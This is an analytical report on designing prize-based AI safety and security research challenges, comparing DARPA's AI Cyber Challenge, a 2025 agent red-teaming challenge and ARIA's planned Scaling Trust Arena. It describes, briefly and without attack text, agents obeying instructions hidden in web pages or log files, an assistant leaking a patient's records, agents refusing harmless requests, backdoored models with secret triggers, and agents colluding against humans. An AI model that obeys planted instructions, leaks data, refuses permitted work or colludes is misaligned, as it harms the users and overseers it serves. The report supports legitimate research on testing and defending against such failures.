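# Designing challenge-based AI safety research programmes: tasks, scoring, openness and operations

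## What is a challenge-based research programme, and what must its funder decide?

A challenge-based research programme pays for results. The funder publishes a task and rules, anyone eligible may attempt it, and those who do best receive the money. In a grant programme, researchers propose projects, and the funder pays the teams it selects before anybody knows whether their ideas will work.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, applied the method to automated computer security as early as 2014, with its Cyber Grand Challenge. Three later programmes show how much the design can vary. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025), computer programs competed to repair software. In an agent red-teaming challenge in the spring of 2025, people competed to make AI systems misbehave. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, plans to open the Scaling Trust Arena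 in early 2027. AI systems there will do business with one another while other entrants attack them.

### The vocabulary

A challenge, in the ordinary sense, is a public task with published rules, on which anyone eligible may compete for money or recognition. In the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, teams submitted nearly 40 programs. The organisers ran each program on the same five pieces of software, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx, and the seven top-scoring teams advanced to the final (DARPA, 2024).

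A benchmark is a self-contained test that scores one system without a live opponent. The Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark is a set of 4,700 attacks that people had already used successfully against AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a database or a payment system. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes replaying those attacks against 19 models. Unlike a live attacker, recorded attacks cannot adapt when the defender changes.

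ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) uses the word "challenge" only for a live session among several agents, each with a task to complete and a security policy to follow. Under this narrower definition, the AI Cyber Challenge would look more like a very large benchmark, since the competing programs worked on software and did not interact with one another.

ARIA gives grants under Scaling Trust as well as the Arena's prizes. A team that wants to build a negotiating tool for AI agents, for instance, can apply at any time through the funding call on ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page, and ARIA reviews proposals every quarter. A bug bounty is somewhere between a grant and a challenge. It is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report, usually with no closing date and no ranking. OpenAI (2026) opened one in March 2026 for abuse and safety risks in its products.

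A red team is a group of entrants whom an organiser pays to make a system fail or break its rules. In one example from the 2025 challenge, an attacker persuades an AI assistant to look up another patient's medical records and disclose them. A leaderboard is the public ranking of entrants by score. Gray Swan, the company that hosted the challenge, ranked entrants by how many different failures they had caused. Under the rules in its *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a second success with the same forbidden behaviour on the same model did not count, and ties went to the faster entrant.

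A grader, which can be a program, an AI model or a human panel, decides whether a submission counts. The AI company Anthropic defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. In the red-teaming challenge, AI judges gave entrants an instant verdict, and human experts heard appeals. A grader can work as designed and still give the wrong result. Anthropic mentions an agent that failed a test as written although it had found a better solution for the user.

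### Three programmes

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research, and promised $29.5 million in prizes. Entrants had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and repairs software vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account, based on the organisers' database and conversations with every finalist team. (Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which also supplied members of the winning team.) They count 42 entrants, slightly more than the "nearly 40" systems that DARPA received for the semifinal, so perhaps a few entrants never submitted one. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked alone for about 143 hours on 53 software projects, and each team had a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language-model credits. The final's scored projects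 contained 63 known vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had written by hand. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, and also found 18 that nobody had planted.

The agent red-teaming challenge was shorter and far cheaper. It ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on Gray Swan's website, with a prize pool of $171,800. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sponsored it together with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models were among those under attack. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a rule the agent had to follow. They ran the agents on 22 language models without telling entrants which was which, and released new scenarios in four waves. Entrants could argue with an agent directly or hide instructions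 in material it would read, such as a web page or a log file, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Gray Swan banned automated tools and required entrants to write every attack by hand, whereas DARPA required the systems in its final to run without people.

Scaling Trust is a £49.8 million programme to build tools with which AI agents can deal securely with agents they have no reason to trust. Its funder, ARIA, gives programme directors full discretion over the projects they support, according to ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?*. (The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has an unrelated evaluation programme that is also called ARIA.) The programme has three tracks. One funds open-source tools, another funds fundamental research, and the third,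 the Arena, is a testing ground where entrants will try out the products of both against opponents. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page now describes the Arena as a physical space in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and red teams will earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. In March 2026 it was still considering starting with a purely digital arena and adding machinery later. Nobody has yet competed in the Arena for prizes, so it illustrates a funder's intentions but provides no evidence yet on whether the design works.

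### Safety and security

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether the harm starts with a malicious user, a badly chosen goal or an unprovoked mistake. AI security is the effort to keep those systems, and the data and powers they hold, under their owners' control when somebody attacks them. Only security presupposes an attacker, since an agent can do damage without one.

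OpenAI has had to draw this line in practice because it runs two bounties. If a user gains access to data or functions beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants that reported to its security bounty, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The safety bounty accepts meaningful abuse and safety risks even when they are not security vulnerabilities. However, it pays nothing for a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model past its own rules, if the result is only rude language or information that anyone could easily find.

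With agents, safety and security overlap a good deal. If an attacker plants an instruction in a log file and an agent obeys it by changing file permissions across a whole computer system, a security failure has led to damage that may well be a safety problem. The red-teaming challenge openly covered both. Experts from the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute judged it together, and Gray Swan told entrants that they were helping with "AI safety research". The challenge also offered a small prize for catching agents that refused harmless requests, which is a fault but not a security breach.

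ARIA takes a firmer position. In the FAQ for *Scaling Trust* (2026), it says that theoretical work on trust in AI is in scope, but that "this is not an AI safety programme" and proposals that lean too far towards safety will be at a disadvantage. It points such applicants to Safeguarded AI, another of its programmes. The programme thesis, also titled *Scaling Trust* (2026), explains why. It separates three things that agents need to act for people: alignment (wanting what their users want), intelligence, and coordination with others who have competing aims. ARIA leaves alignment and intelligence to industry and funds coordination, on the theory that good security tools can make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

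So the label fairly describes what ARIA will fund, but it is a poor guide to the problems the Arena's designers have to solve. They must measure whether an agent keeps a rule while a clever opponent pushes it to break that rule, as someone testing a safety rule would. An agent that never talks to anyone never leaks anything, so they must also stop agents from earning a perfect record by doing nothing, a problem ARIA itself raises. They will also collect working attacks and have to decide when it is responsible to publish them.

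A competition may also teach its competitors dangerous capabilities, a concern that would be familiar to anyone designing a safety challenge. In its thesis, ARIA worries that agents trained in cryptography could collude against humans, and that faster progress on autonomous systems that nobody can interpret carries significant risks. It plans an independent committee to consider the Arena's safety, including challenges that might produce dangerous capabilities.

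The resemblance has a limit. A red team can show that an agent gives way under attack, but a good record against red teams is much weaker evidence that an agent will pursue the right goal when nobody is attacking it, which is the central worry for many safety researchers. Lessons from these three programmes about scoring, secrecy and logistics should carry over to safety work fairly well, but a high score in any of them would not be evidence that a system is aligned.

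### Five decisions

Whoever sets up a challenge has to settle five things: the task, the scoring, the money, the openness of the platform and the operations.

The task is what entrants must do. DARPA asked for programs that repair software flaws, AISI and Gray Swan asked people to break AI systems, and ARIA wants both builders and breakers in one programme. Scoring covers what counts as success, how much each success is worth and who or what grades it. Zhang and colleagues report that DARPA's organisers gave more points for repairing a flaw than for proving it existed, because a repair saves a developer more work.

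Money covers the size of the prizes, how the organiser divides them and any help entrants get beforehand. A small university group could hardly have entered DARPA's final if it had to pay for its own computing. Openness covers who may enter, what they may see and what becomes public afterwards. Finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge had to agree to release their systems as open-source software before accepting a prize. Gray Swan's entrants had to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the event. Operations cover the work needed to put the rules into practice: building and testing the platform, hearing appeals and keeping entrants from attacking the platform.

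A funder has to make these decisions together, because each one limits the others. The simplest example is whether to keep test material secret. Language models learn from public text and code, so a system tested on well-known vulnerabilities may do well because its model has already seen the answers. This is called contamination, and DARPA's organisers wrote most of their test vulnerabilities by hand to avoid it. ART's makers also feared that developers would tune their models to the known attacks and improve on the test without becoming more secure in general. They planned to release test cases but keep a private leaderboard.

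Secrecy of this kind protects the score, but it also stops outsiders from checking it. When DARPA announced the results of its final, it said that 70 vulnerabilities had been planted. The competition's administrator later revised that number to 63. The systems had still found 54, so their success rate rose from 77% to 86%. The correction was presumably honest, and DARPA posted it openly. But the agency had not yet published the challenges on the day of the announcement, so outsiders could not check the original number.

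An organiser can avoid this by publishing the test after the contest, as DARPA undertook to do. Outsiders can then check the old scores, but the material may end up in the training data of the next generation of models, and the next contest needs a new test. ART's makers intend to update their test with attacks from future competitions. That is sensible, but somebody has to run those competitions and pay for them, so the decision about openness is also one about operations and money.

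## When does a prize work better than a grant, and how should the money be divided?

When a team fails to win a prize, it has spent its own money rather than the funder's, as it would have with a grant. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, count this transfer of risk among the sponsor's main benefits. Another is access to a wider pool of people. InnoCentive, a company that runs contests for industrial laboratories, could put a chemistry problem in front of 95,000 registered scientists, usually for a reward of $10,000 to $50,000.

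In return, the funder has to say in advance what a good result is and be able to recognise one. Terwiesch and Xu rule out contests for very complex problems whose parts don't separate cleanly, because coordinating the entrants would cost too much. Challenge Works' *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026) gives a similar test: prizes suit problems where the goal is clear but nobody knows what the best solution will look like or who will find it. (Challenge Works runs prizes for a living, so it has an interest in the method, but this test would turn away a fair number of clients.)

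Some AI safety work suits a prize because success is easy to judge. For example, an attack either makes an agent disclose a medical record or it doesn't. Other work doesn't suit a prize, and ARIA funds some of it with grants. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) offers £100,000 to £3 million per project for tools and fundamental research. ARIA hopes the results will include an impossibility result, a proof that a whole class of designs can never work. Such a proof would be very useful, but it would be hard to write prize rules for one when nobody knows whether it exists.

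Prizes also leave entrants freer to drop a bad idea and try another. As Challenge Works points out, a team on a grant usually has to deliver what its contract promised.

### Duplicated effort

The obvious complaint about prizes is that they waste money. If ten teams work on the same problem and one wins, the other nine have spent their budgets on work the funder won't use.

Whether this duplication is waste depends on how much the funder knows. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to stop an agent from leaking data, each with an independent 10% chance of working. A funder who gives one team £100,000 to try one of them has a 10% chance of success. If ten teams each try a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if all ten teams try the same approach, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance is still 10% and the other nine budgets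 are wasted. Duplication is worthwhile when the teams try different approaches and nobody can tell beforehand which will work. If the funder already knows the right approach, it should hire someone to carry it out.

The funder could also give out ten grants, for £1 million in total. If it instead offered a £1 million prize payable only for a working solution, it would pay £650,000 on average, but the teams would spend £1 million between them trying to win. The prize would have to be about £1.5 million for them to break even. So the funder can't entirely escape the cost of failure, because entrants who care about money will want a bigger prize to compensate.

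The prize can still be a better deal because the funder doesn't need to know who the ten teams are, and because entrants often want something besides the money. TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, offered cash in only about a third of its algorithm contests, and its executives told researchers that people performed much the same without it. Programmers cared about their public ratings, which some employers used in hiring.

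### The decision to enter

Suppose a funder offers £1 million for the best entry, and 20 equally good teams are considering it. If all 20 enter, each has a one-in-20 chance of winning, so entering is worth £50,000 on average. If an entry costs £100,000 to build, a team with no other source of money should stay out. If ten teams stay out, each of the other ten has a one-in-ten chance and breaks even on average. A funder who expected 20 serious entries may therefore get only ten.

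| Arrangement | Chance of a prize | Average winnings | Team's own cost | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One £1m prize, 20 teams | 5% | £50,000 | £100,000 | −£50,000 |
| One £1m prize, 10 teams | 10% | £100,000 | £100,000 | £0 |
| Five £200,000 prizes, 20 teams | 25% | £50,000 | £100,000 | −£50,000 |
| One £1m prize, 20 teams, £60,000 of free computing each | 5% | £50,000 | £40,000 | +£10,000 |

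When teams are equally good, splitting the prize among several winners doesn't change each team's expected winnings, but it raises its chance of winning something. A small company might accept a 25% chance of £200,000 but refuse a 5% chance of £1 million, since losing could close it down.

Free computing also changes the average, but giving it to every team is expensive. At £60,000 each, 20 teams would need £1.2 million, which is more than the prize. Organisers can save money by waiting until a qualifying round has reduced the number of teams. DARPA, for example, gave its cloud and language-model budgets only to seven finalists.

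Another way is to pay once for something that all entrants can use. ARIA is offering £200,000 to £2 million per project for tools, including open-source "basic agents" that any entrant in the Arena can take as a starting point. If a £1 million agent saved 20 teams £60,000 each, it would cost less than giving them the £1.2 million directly, and more teams could use it at no extra cost. But if everyone starts from the same template, the entries may come out alike, which would defeat the purpose of inviting many people. ARIA wants to fund several different designs, which should reduce this risk.

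The entry calculation is also why some challenges need little prize money. The prize pool of the 2025 red-teaming challenge came to less than $90 for each of its almost 2,000 participants, but they could compete by typing into a website in their spare time, which takes far less work than building a cyber reasoning system.

### How many entrants?

Economists used to advise against open entry. As more competitors enter, each is less likely to win and so has less reason to try. In some models, the ideal number of competitors was two, enough to create rivalry while leaving each with a 50% chance of winning.

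Terwiesch and Xu argued that this advice ignored the value of variety. In their model, the quality of an entry is the sum of the entrant's expertise, luck and an improvement from effort, which has diminishing returns. An entrant who can run several experiments submits the best one. The sponsor cares only about the best entry overall. As they put it, a research department would prefer 100 bad ideas and one outstanding idea to 101 good ones. Extra entrants reduce everybody's effort but also give the sponsor more chances at an outstanding entry, and this gain sometimes outweighs the loss of effort.

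The balance depends on the kind of problem. Terwiesch and Xu distinguish three kinds. In routine engineering, expertise and effort decide the outcome. In "ideation", the sponsor's taste matters and nobody can predict it. In trial and error, entrants learn whether something works only by trying it. The red-teaming challenge was mostly trial and error, since attackers tried a prompt and got an instant verdict. Building a cyber reasoning system is probably closer to engineering, although the 2025 finalists could hardly have known which of their designs would do best.

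They also found that the sponsor can get better work by letting the award rise with performance instead of fixing it in advance. A contestant who is comfortably ahead has little reason to improve for a fixed prize, but has more reason to if every improvement raises the award.

Körpeoğlu and Cho, in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, show that some highly expert entrants may work harder as the number of entrants grows, correcting mistakes in Terwiesch and Xu's argument that every entrant eases off. They explain that with more rivals, the best of them is likely to be better, so an expert has to do more to win. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) work from a similar prediction that extra competition hardly affects the weakest entrants, discourages those in the middle and spurs on the best.

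The best data come from TopCoder. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied its algorithm contests from 2001 to 2007. TopCoder divided each contest into virtual "rooms" of up to 20 programmers. Every room in a division got the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, but programmers competed for rank and money only within their own room. Some programmers registered and then didn't turn up, so room sizes varied, mostly between 15 and 20, for reasons unrelated to the problems. The result was close to an experiment. The study compared rooms that faced the same problem and adjusted for the programmers' skill ratings. It had 9,661 observations, each of one room working on one problem, across 645 problems.

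They also distinguished problems in one field, which usually had a standard method, from problems that combined several fields. A one-field problem about stacking playing cards into a bridge drew 264 submissions, 82% of them correct. In a problem about basketball strategy, which combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, 338 people opened the question and 47 solved it. One competitor remarked that almost everyone who solved it had used a different method.

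| Effect of one extra rival, in points | Average score in the room | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 (not statistically significant) |
| Problems in one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems in several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score was about 283 points, and going from 15 competitors to 20 lowered it by roughly 23 points, or 8%. The best score barely changed overall, but it fell on single-field problems and rose slightly on problems that crossed fields.

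I'd be wary of the last figure if it were the only evidence for open entry.

Boudreau and colleagues show convincingly that extra rivals do less harm on uncertain problems. But they give no margin of error for the net gain of 2.2 points, so it is safer to read it as no harm than as an improvement.

In their results, scores near the top of the distribution fell most, by 9.4 points at the 90th percentile for each extra rival, compared with 1.7 at the median. This also seems to conflict with the idea that competition spurs on the best. But these are percentiles of scores, not skill, and the researchers warn that the points scale may explain the pattern, since a score can't fall below zero.

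It isn't clear how far 75-minute contests can guide a two-year programme, since TopCoder's programmers risked an evening rather than £100,000. The rooms were also similar in size. Adding contests with smaller and larger groups gave almost the same drop in the average score, but these figures are still a poor basis for predicting what happens when a field grows from 20 entrants to 2,000. The general advice still seems sound, which is to admit many entrants when the problem is uncertain, and to keep the field small, or just hire someone, when there is a standard method.

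TopCoder split competitors into small rooms, partly to avoid intimidating them with a crowd of several hundred and partly to spread the prize money. With the same approach, a funder could admit everyone to a popular contest and still give each entrant a reasonable chance of winning something.

### One prize or several?

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how a competition should divide £100 between first and second place. He proposed a ratio of three to one but did not say exactly what the organiser was trying to achieve.

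Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, worked out how an organiser should divide prize money to get the most total effort. If each extra hour of effort is no harder for an entrant than the last, the organiser should put all the money into a single prize. If each extra hour is harder than the last, several prizes may be better. For example, the economist Avinash Dixit reportedly offers $20 to the student who keeps clapping longest at the end of his game theory course. Moldovanu and Sela recommend several prizes instead, because clapping gets much more painful with time.

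The reasoning goes as follows. A bigger first prize makes everybody try harder, especially the ablest entrants, who are likeliest to win it. A second prize encourages weaker entrants, who have a better chance of coming second than first, but the ablest relax a little because losing now costs them less. When the cost of effort rises in a straight line, an entrant's effort is

b(c) = A(c)V₁ + B(c)V₂

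where V₁ and V₂ are the two prizes and c is the entrant's cost of effort, which is low for able people. A(c) and B(c) measure how strongly each prize motivates that entrant. Moving £1 from first prize to second changes effort by B(c) − A(c), which is negative for strong entrants and positive for weak ones. Moldovanu and Sela prove that the average is always negative, so the second prize isn't worth having.

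This can reverse when the cost of effort rises steeply. Strong entrants are then already working so hard that a smaller first prize reduces their effort only a little, while weak entrants are doing less and can more easily add effort. In an example from Moldovanu and Sela's 2000 working paper, with three entrants and costs that rise with the square of effort, the best split is about 63% for the winner and 37% for the runner-up, which is more even than Galton's ratio.

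Building AI agents probably takes rising effort of this kind, since a team can often get a rough version working quickly and then spend months on the last few improvements. Nobody seems to have measured this for a challenge like the Arena, so a funder shouldn't treat 63:37 as a fixed rule. The split also depends on what the funder wants. Total effort is a reasonable goal for an organiser who hopes to build up a research field, but one who needs a single excellent tool should care about the best entry, as Terwiesch and Xu assume.

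The basic model also lets people take part without any fixed cost, but the entry calculation shows that such a cost can determine whether they enter. In Moldovanu and Sela's three-person example with a single prize, the organiser does best by charging no entry fee, because a fee drives away weaker entrants whose effort was worth having. A £100,000 engineering bill would also drive them away, without bringing the organiser any revenue.

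### Two prize schedules

DARPA spread the AI Cyber Challenge's money over three stages. It gave $1 million each to seven small businesses, which it chose from written proposals before they had competed. At the semifinal in 2024, each of the top seven teams won $2 million. The final in 2025 paid $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million to the top three. DARPA advertised the full $29.5 million as prizes, although the first $7 million worked much more like grants.

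Almost half the money went to the semifinalists, and the seventh-placed team got as much as the first. This rewarded teams for building something solid enough to qualify and gave them little reason to gamble on a design that might come first or fail completely. With about 40 equally good entrants, the semifinal alone would have been worth an average of $350,000 to each, with a better than one-in-six chance of winning a prize. A single prize of the same total at the end would have had the same average value, but 39 of the 40 teams would have received nothing after two years.

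The final divided its prize money less evenly. Four of the seven finalists won no further prize, and first place paid more than twice as much as third. Every finalist had already won $2 million in the semifinal, so DARPA could reward winning with less risk that teams would run out of money along the way.

ARIA plans to award prizes more continuously. In March 2026 it tentatively set aside £250,000 a quarter to split among active challenges, plus a £1 million grand prize for each "season" of the Arena. The February call for proposals describes four quarterly seasons and an initial prize pool of £8 million. If a season lasts a quarter, ARIA would pay out £1.25 million per season, and the pool would last six seasons with £500,000 left over.

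The quarterly money rewards whoever is ahead now, so a team that missed the spring can enter in the summer, and a team that has fallen behind can drop out without wasting a year. But the prizes may be small. With five active challenges, each would have £50,000. If 20 equally good teams entered one challenge, that money would be worth £2,500 on average to each team. That might pay for adapting an existing agent to a new task, but hardly for building an agent. ARIA therefore depends on the grand prize, its free basic agents and teams' other reasons for taking part.

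On this reading, the grand prize is 80% of each season's money, so its rules matter more than those of any single challenge. Teams will have reason to build general agents if ARIA gives the prize to the agent that does best across many challenges, but they will specialise if one lucrative challenge can decide the winner. As of March, ARIA also hadn't said how it would divide the money between agents that do useful work and red teams that attack them. If the red teams get too little, the agents may look secure only because few good attackers took part.

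Some theory supports paying out part of the prize money before the contest ends. Sela and Tsahi, in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Best-of-Three All-Pay Auctions*, analyse a contest in which two players meet up to three times. If the players are equally strong, it makes no difference when the organiser pays. If one is stronger, the organiser gets more total effort by offering some of the money in the early rounds than by saving it all for the overall winner. A global competition is very different from a two-player contest, but a public challenge should certainly expect unequal teams.

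### Do prizes favour teams that already have money?

Prizes can favour established teams over new ones. A company that was already going to build a secure agent may need to spend only £20,000 more to enter it, while a new team has to find the full £100,000. If the average prize is £50,000, the company enters and the new team stays out, even if they are equally good. The funder then sees mainly established teams and may conclude that nobody else had any ideas.

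A prize that is formally open to everyone may still favour people who can find a sponsor. DARPA's driverless car races of 2004 to 2007 are a mild example. Challenge Works presents them as a success, and they did help to start an industry. But it also notes that many teams came from universities and that Volkswagen, General Motors, Honeywell and Raytheon were sponsoring teams by 2007.

Challenge Works replies that prizes compare well with the alternatives, since grant-makers tend to pay more attention to a team's track record. It adds that organisers can also offer seed money, grants for finalists and technical help. It did this in the Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance, which offered £8 million for a rapid test to help doctors decide whether a patient needs antibiotics. Promising teams received three rounds of seed funding during the competition, which stayed open for almost ten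 years, longer than most new companies could have waited for a single payment.

The first reply is fair, but it only shows that grants have the same problem. The second is stronger, although with seed funding the funder is choosing teams again, which a prize was supposed to avoid. But that choice matters less. DARPA's small-business awards didn't decide who won, and teams without one could still enter. Trail of Bits, one of the seven companies that received $1 million at the start, finished second in the final. That shows DARPA could spot a good team early, but not that the team needed the money to enter.

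A programme can also combine prizes and grants, using each for what it does better. About a sixth of Scaling Trust's £49.8 million budget is in the initial prize pool, and ARIA plans to use the Arena's results when it decides whom to support next. It will consider both the top performers and agents that could become top performers with more funding. A team that comes eighth on a small budget might then get a grant, which it wouldn't get from prizes based only on rank.

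Unequal access to computing power remains a problem. ARIA says it doesn't aim to guarantee fairness between entrants with different hardware or computing budgets, though some challenges may reward cheaper systems. If an agent wins because its owner could afford to run it for ten times as long, the prize partly rewards the owner's budget. A separate prize for the best agent below a fixed computing cost would give smaller teams a realistic chance of winning.

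## What should entrants be asked to do?

Most challenges ask entrants for a working system, a failure in somebody else's system, a new test, or a written argument. The AI Cyber Challenge asked for systems, and the 2025 red-teaming challenge asked for failures. SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety, paid for new tests, and the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest paid for written proposals on an unsolved problem in AI alignment.

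| Task | Example | How the organiser checks an entry | What the funder learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a system | AI Cyber Challenge | Runs it on software with known flaws | How well whole designs work |
| Find failures | 2025 red-teaming challenge | Sees whether each attack worked | Which failures are possible |
| Build a test | SafeBench | Experts study it | What the field could be measuring |
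| Write an argument | Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest | Experts look for a counterexample | Which ideas fail, and why |

A computer can check most attacks and repairs, but experts have to read a proposed test or an argument. The entries a computer can check usually take more work to produce. A team needs many months to build a cyber reasoning system, whereas one person can write a proposal in a few evenings.

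### Building a system

DARPA based the tasks in its final on a software developer's ordinary work. A full scan simulated the release of a new version, and a system had to search the whole program for flaws and repair them. An incremental scan simulated a developer adding new code, and the system only had to examine the change. The organisers also sent the systems 13 automated security warnings, five of them false, and asked which were real. Finally, each system had to combine everything it had found about a flaw into a single report.

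| | Full scans | Incremental scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored projects | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Known flaws | 33 | 30 | 63 |

The 48 projects came from 24 software repositories. They ranged from libexif, a 16,000-line library that reads the data attached to photographs, to Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines. Fourteen were in C and ten in Java. Zhang and colleagues count 34 types of flaw among them.

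That is a broad test, but less broad than it looks. Wireshark alone had 12 of the 63 flaws. Together with two Java programs for handling documents, PDFBox and POI, it had 28, or 44%. Seven repositories had no known flaw at all. A system that happened to work badly on Wireshark could therefore miss almost a fifth of the flaws for one reason, while a system that failed on all seven of the others would lose nothing on the known ones. (Projects without a planted flaw still had a purpose, because the organisers wanted to see whether the systems would find flaws that nobody knew about.)

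The organisers wrote flaws by hand to avoid contamination, but modelled most of them on old, publicly known ones. A language model trained on the originals may still have some advantage.

Planting flaws can leave clues, too. In the incremental scans, the changes with a planted flaw were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while those without one ran from about 3,200 lines to over a million. A team that guessed this pattern could have used the size of a change to predict whether it contained a planted flaw. The next organiser could avoid this by planting some flaws in large changes and including some small changes without one.

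#### Breadth against difficulty

With a fixed budget, testing entrants on more projects leaves less to spend on each. Each finalist had about $2,500 per project. If DARPA had used 20 projects, each finalist could have spent about $6,750 per project, enough to look for flaws that take much longer to find. But the result would have depended more on which projects DARPA chose.

How hard the flaws should be depends on what teams can already do. The standard technique for finding this kind of flaw is fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. All seven finalists used it. If fuzzing alone could find half of a challenge's flaws, every competent team would find that half, and the ranking would depend on the rest. The easy flaws would show whether a system worked at all and spare weaker teams a score of zero, but they would reveal little about new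 ideas.

The final standings suggest that fuzzing alone wasn't enough to win. Zhang and colleagues describe five teams that combined fuzzing with language models that searched for flaws directly. The other two teams concentrated on fuzzing and finished sixth and seventh. This is weak evidence, because there were only seven teams and their systems differed in many other ways.

The checking method also limits the task. In the semifinal, the organisers had to do a lot of engineering to adapt each repository. For the final they switched to OSS-Fuzz, an existing service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. It relies on harnesses, small programs that pass an input to the part of the software under test. Five of the 53 projects had no harness, so the organisers left them out of the scoring. Entrants proved a flaw by supplying an input that made the software misbehave, so the final favoured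 flaws that could be demonstrated this way. A mistake in a program's file-access rules might never cause a crash, and a challenge built like this one could easily miss it.

When entrants build a system, the funder learns about whole designs, and the finalists' designs were very different. Team Atlanta, which won, combined several independent methods of finding flaws with eight repair agents. Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided the most expensive reasoning models and broke the work into small steps for cheaper ones. The fourth-placed team, Fuzzing Brain, had a language model write over 90% of its code and finished ahead of a university team whose system had 53 components.

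The results don't show that simple designs beat complicated ones, because the winner's design was complicated too. A ranking of seven systems can't show which part of each one mattered. To find out, someone has to test the systems afterwards with pieces removed, which is easier when the rules require entrants to publish their code.

### Finding failures

An advantage of asking entrants to find failures is that one successful attack proves a particular failure can happen, and people can learn from it without understanding the attacker's overall method.

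Unsuccessful attacks are much less informative than successful ones. In the 2025 red-teaming challenge, about 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded. The total includes beginners' first guesses as well as experts' refined attacks, so 3.4% is not a real attacker's chance of success. The attempts were also limited to the 44 scenarios the organisers chose. If none of those gave an agent the power to delete backups, for example, two thousand people could attack for a month without showing whether an agent would delete them.

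The wording of the task may also change what entrants find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some named one narrow risk and listed what counted as harmful, while others left attackers to decide for themselves.

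They then ran an experiment with five real sets of instructions, including ones that Gray Swan and AISI had written for people. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. For each version, an attacking model produced 100 attacks, which the researchers tried on five other models, making 22,500 attempts in total. The attacking model and its method stayed the same throughout.

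| Feature of the instructions | More attacks succeeded | Fewer attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Very broad or very specific | In between |
| Length | Short or long | Medium |
| Examples | Included | Left out |
| Explicit definition of harm | Left out | Included |

Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they used a frontier model, one of the most capable available, as both attacker and target.

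The result on detail is the most convincing because the researchers changed the level of detail themselves. They didn't vary length, examples and definitions separately. Those features came with the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways, so the effect of any one of these features is hard to isolate. The attackers were language models, and people may react differently, particularly when they can ask the organisers what a rule means.

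Even if the results hold for people, an organiser shouldn't delete its definitions to get more successful attacks. Entrants and judges need a shared idea of what counts, or every appeal becomes an argument about the rules. A higher success rate may also only mean that attackers found easier or less important failures. The more useful lesson is to publish the instructions with the results, as Feffer and colleagues recommend, since two exercises with different instructions may not measure the same thing.

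An organiser could also give half the entrants a broad request and the other half a specific one, with the same models and prize money for both groups. This would cost very little and show whether one group missed a whole class of failure that the other found.

### Building a test

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, ran SafeBench, a competition to create benchmarks that would help people assess or reduce risks from AI. It opened in March 2024 and accepted entries until February 2025 in four areas: resistance to attack, monitoring, alignment, and uses of AI that improve safety. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, provided the $250,000 in prizes. Three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each.

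The three top prizes went to Cybench, AgentDojo and BackdoorLLM. Cybench uses 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions to measure how much a model could help somebody break into computers. AgentDojo tests whether an agent can do office work, such as handling email and bank payments, when the material it reads contains hidden malicious instructions. BackdoorLLM deals with models that behave normally until a secret trigger appears in their input. One of the smaller prizes went to BioLP-bench, which tests whether models can spot mistakes in instructions for biology experiments.

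At least one of these tests has been useful to a later funder, ARIA, which lists AgentDojo among the reference points for its Arena. Paying for tests is attractive because a good one can be used by many researchers for years, including some who have never heard of the competition.

It's less clear how much of this work the prizes caused. JailBreakV, one of the five smaller winners, came out in April 2024, within weeks of the competition's opening, so its makers must have started before they could read the rules. SafeBench may have rewarded good work that would have appeared anyway. A prize can still help by drawing attention to a test and encouraging people to use it, but that is a different benefit from prompting new research.

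Checking a test is harder than checking an attack. A judge can confirm that the code runs and that current models score neither 0% nor 100%, but must also decide whether the test measures the right thing. A test of "honesty" might mostly measure whether a model knows the answers. Scores would then rise as models became more capable, even if they were no more honest. Judges may not discover this until researchers have tried the test on many models.

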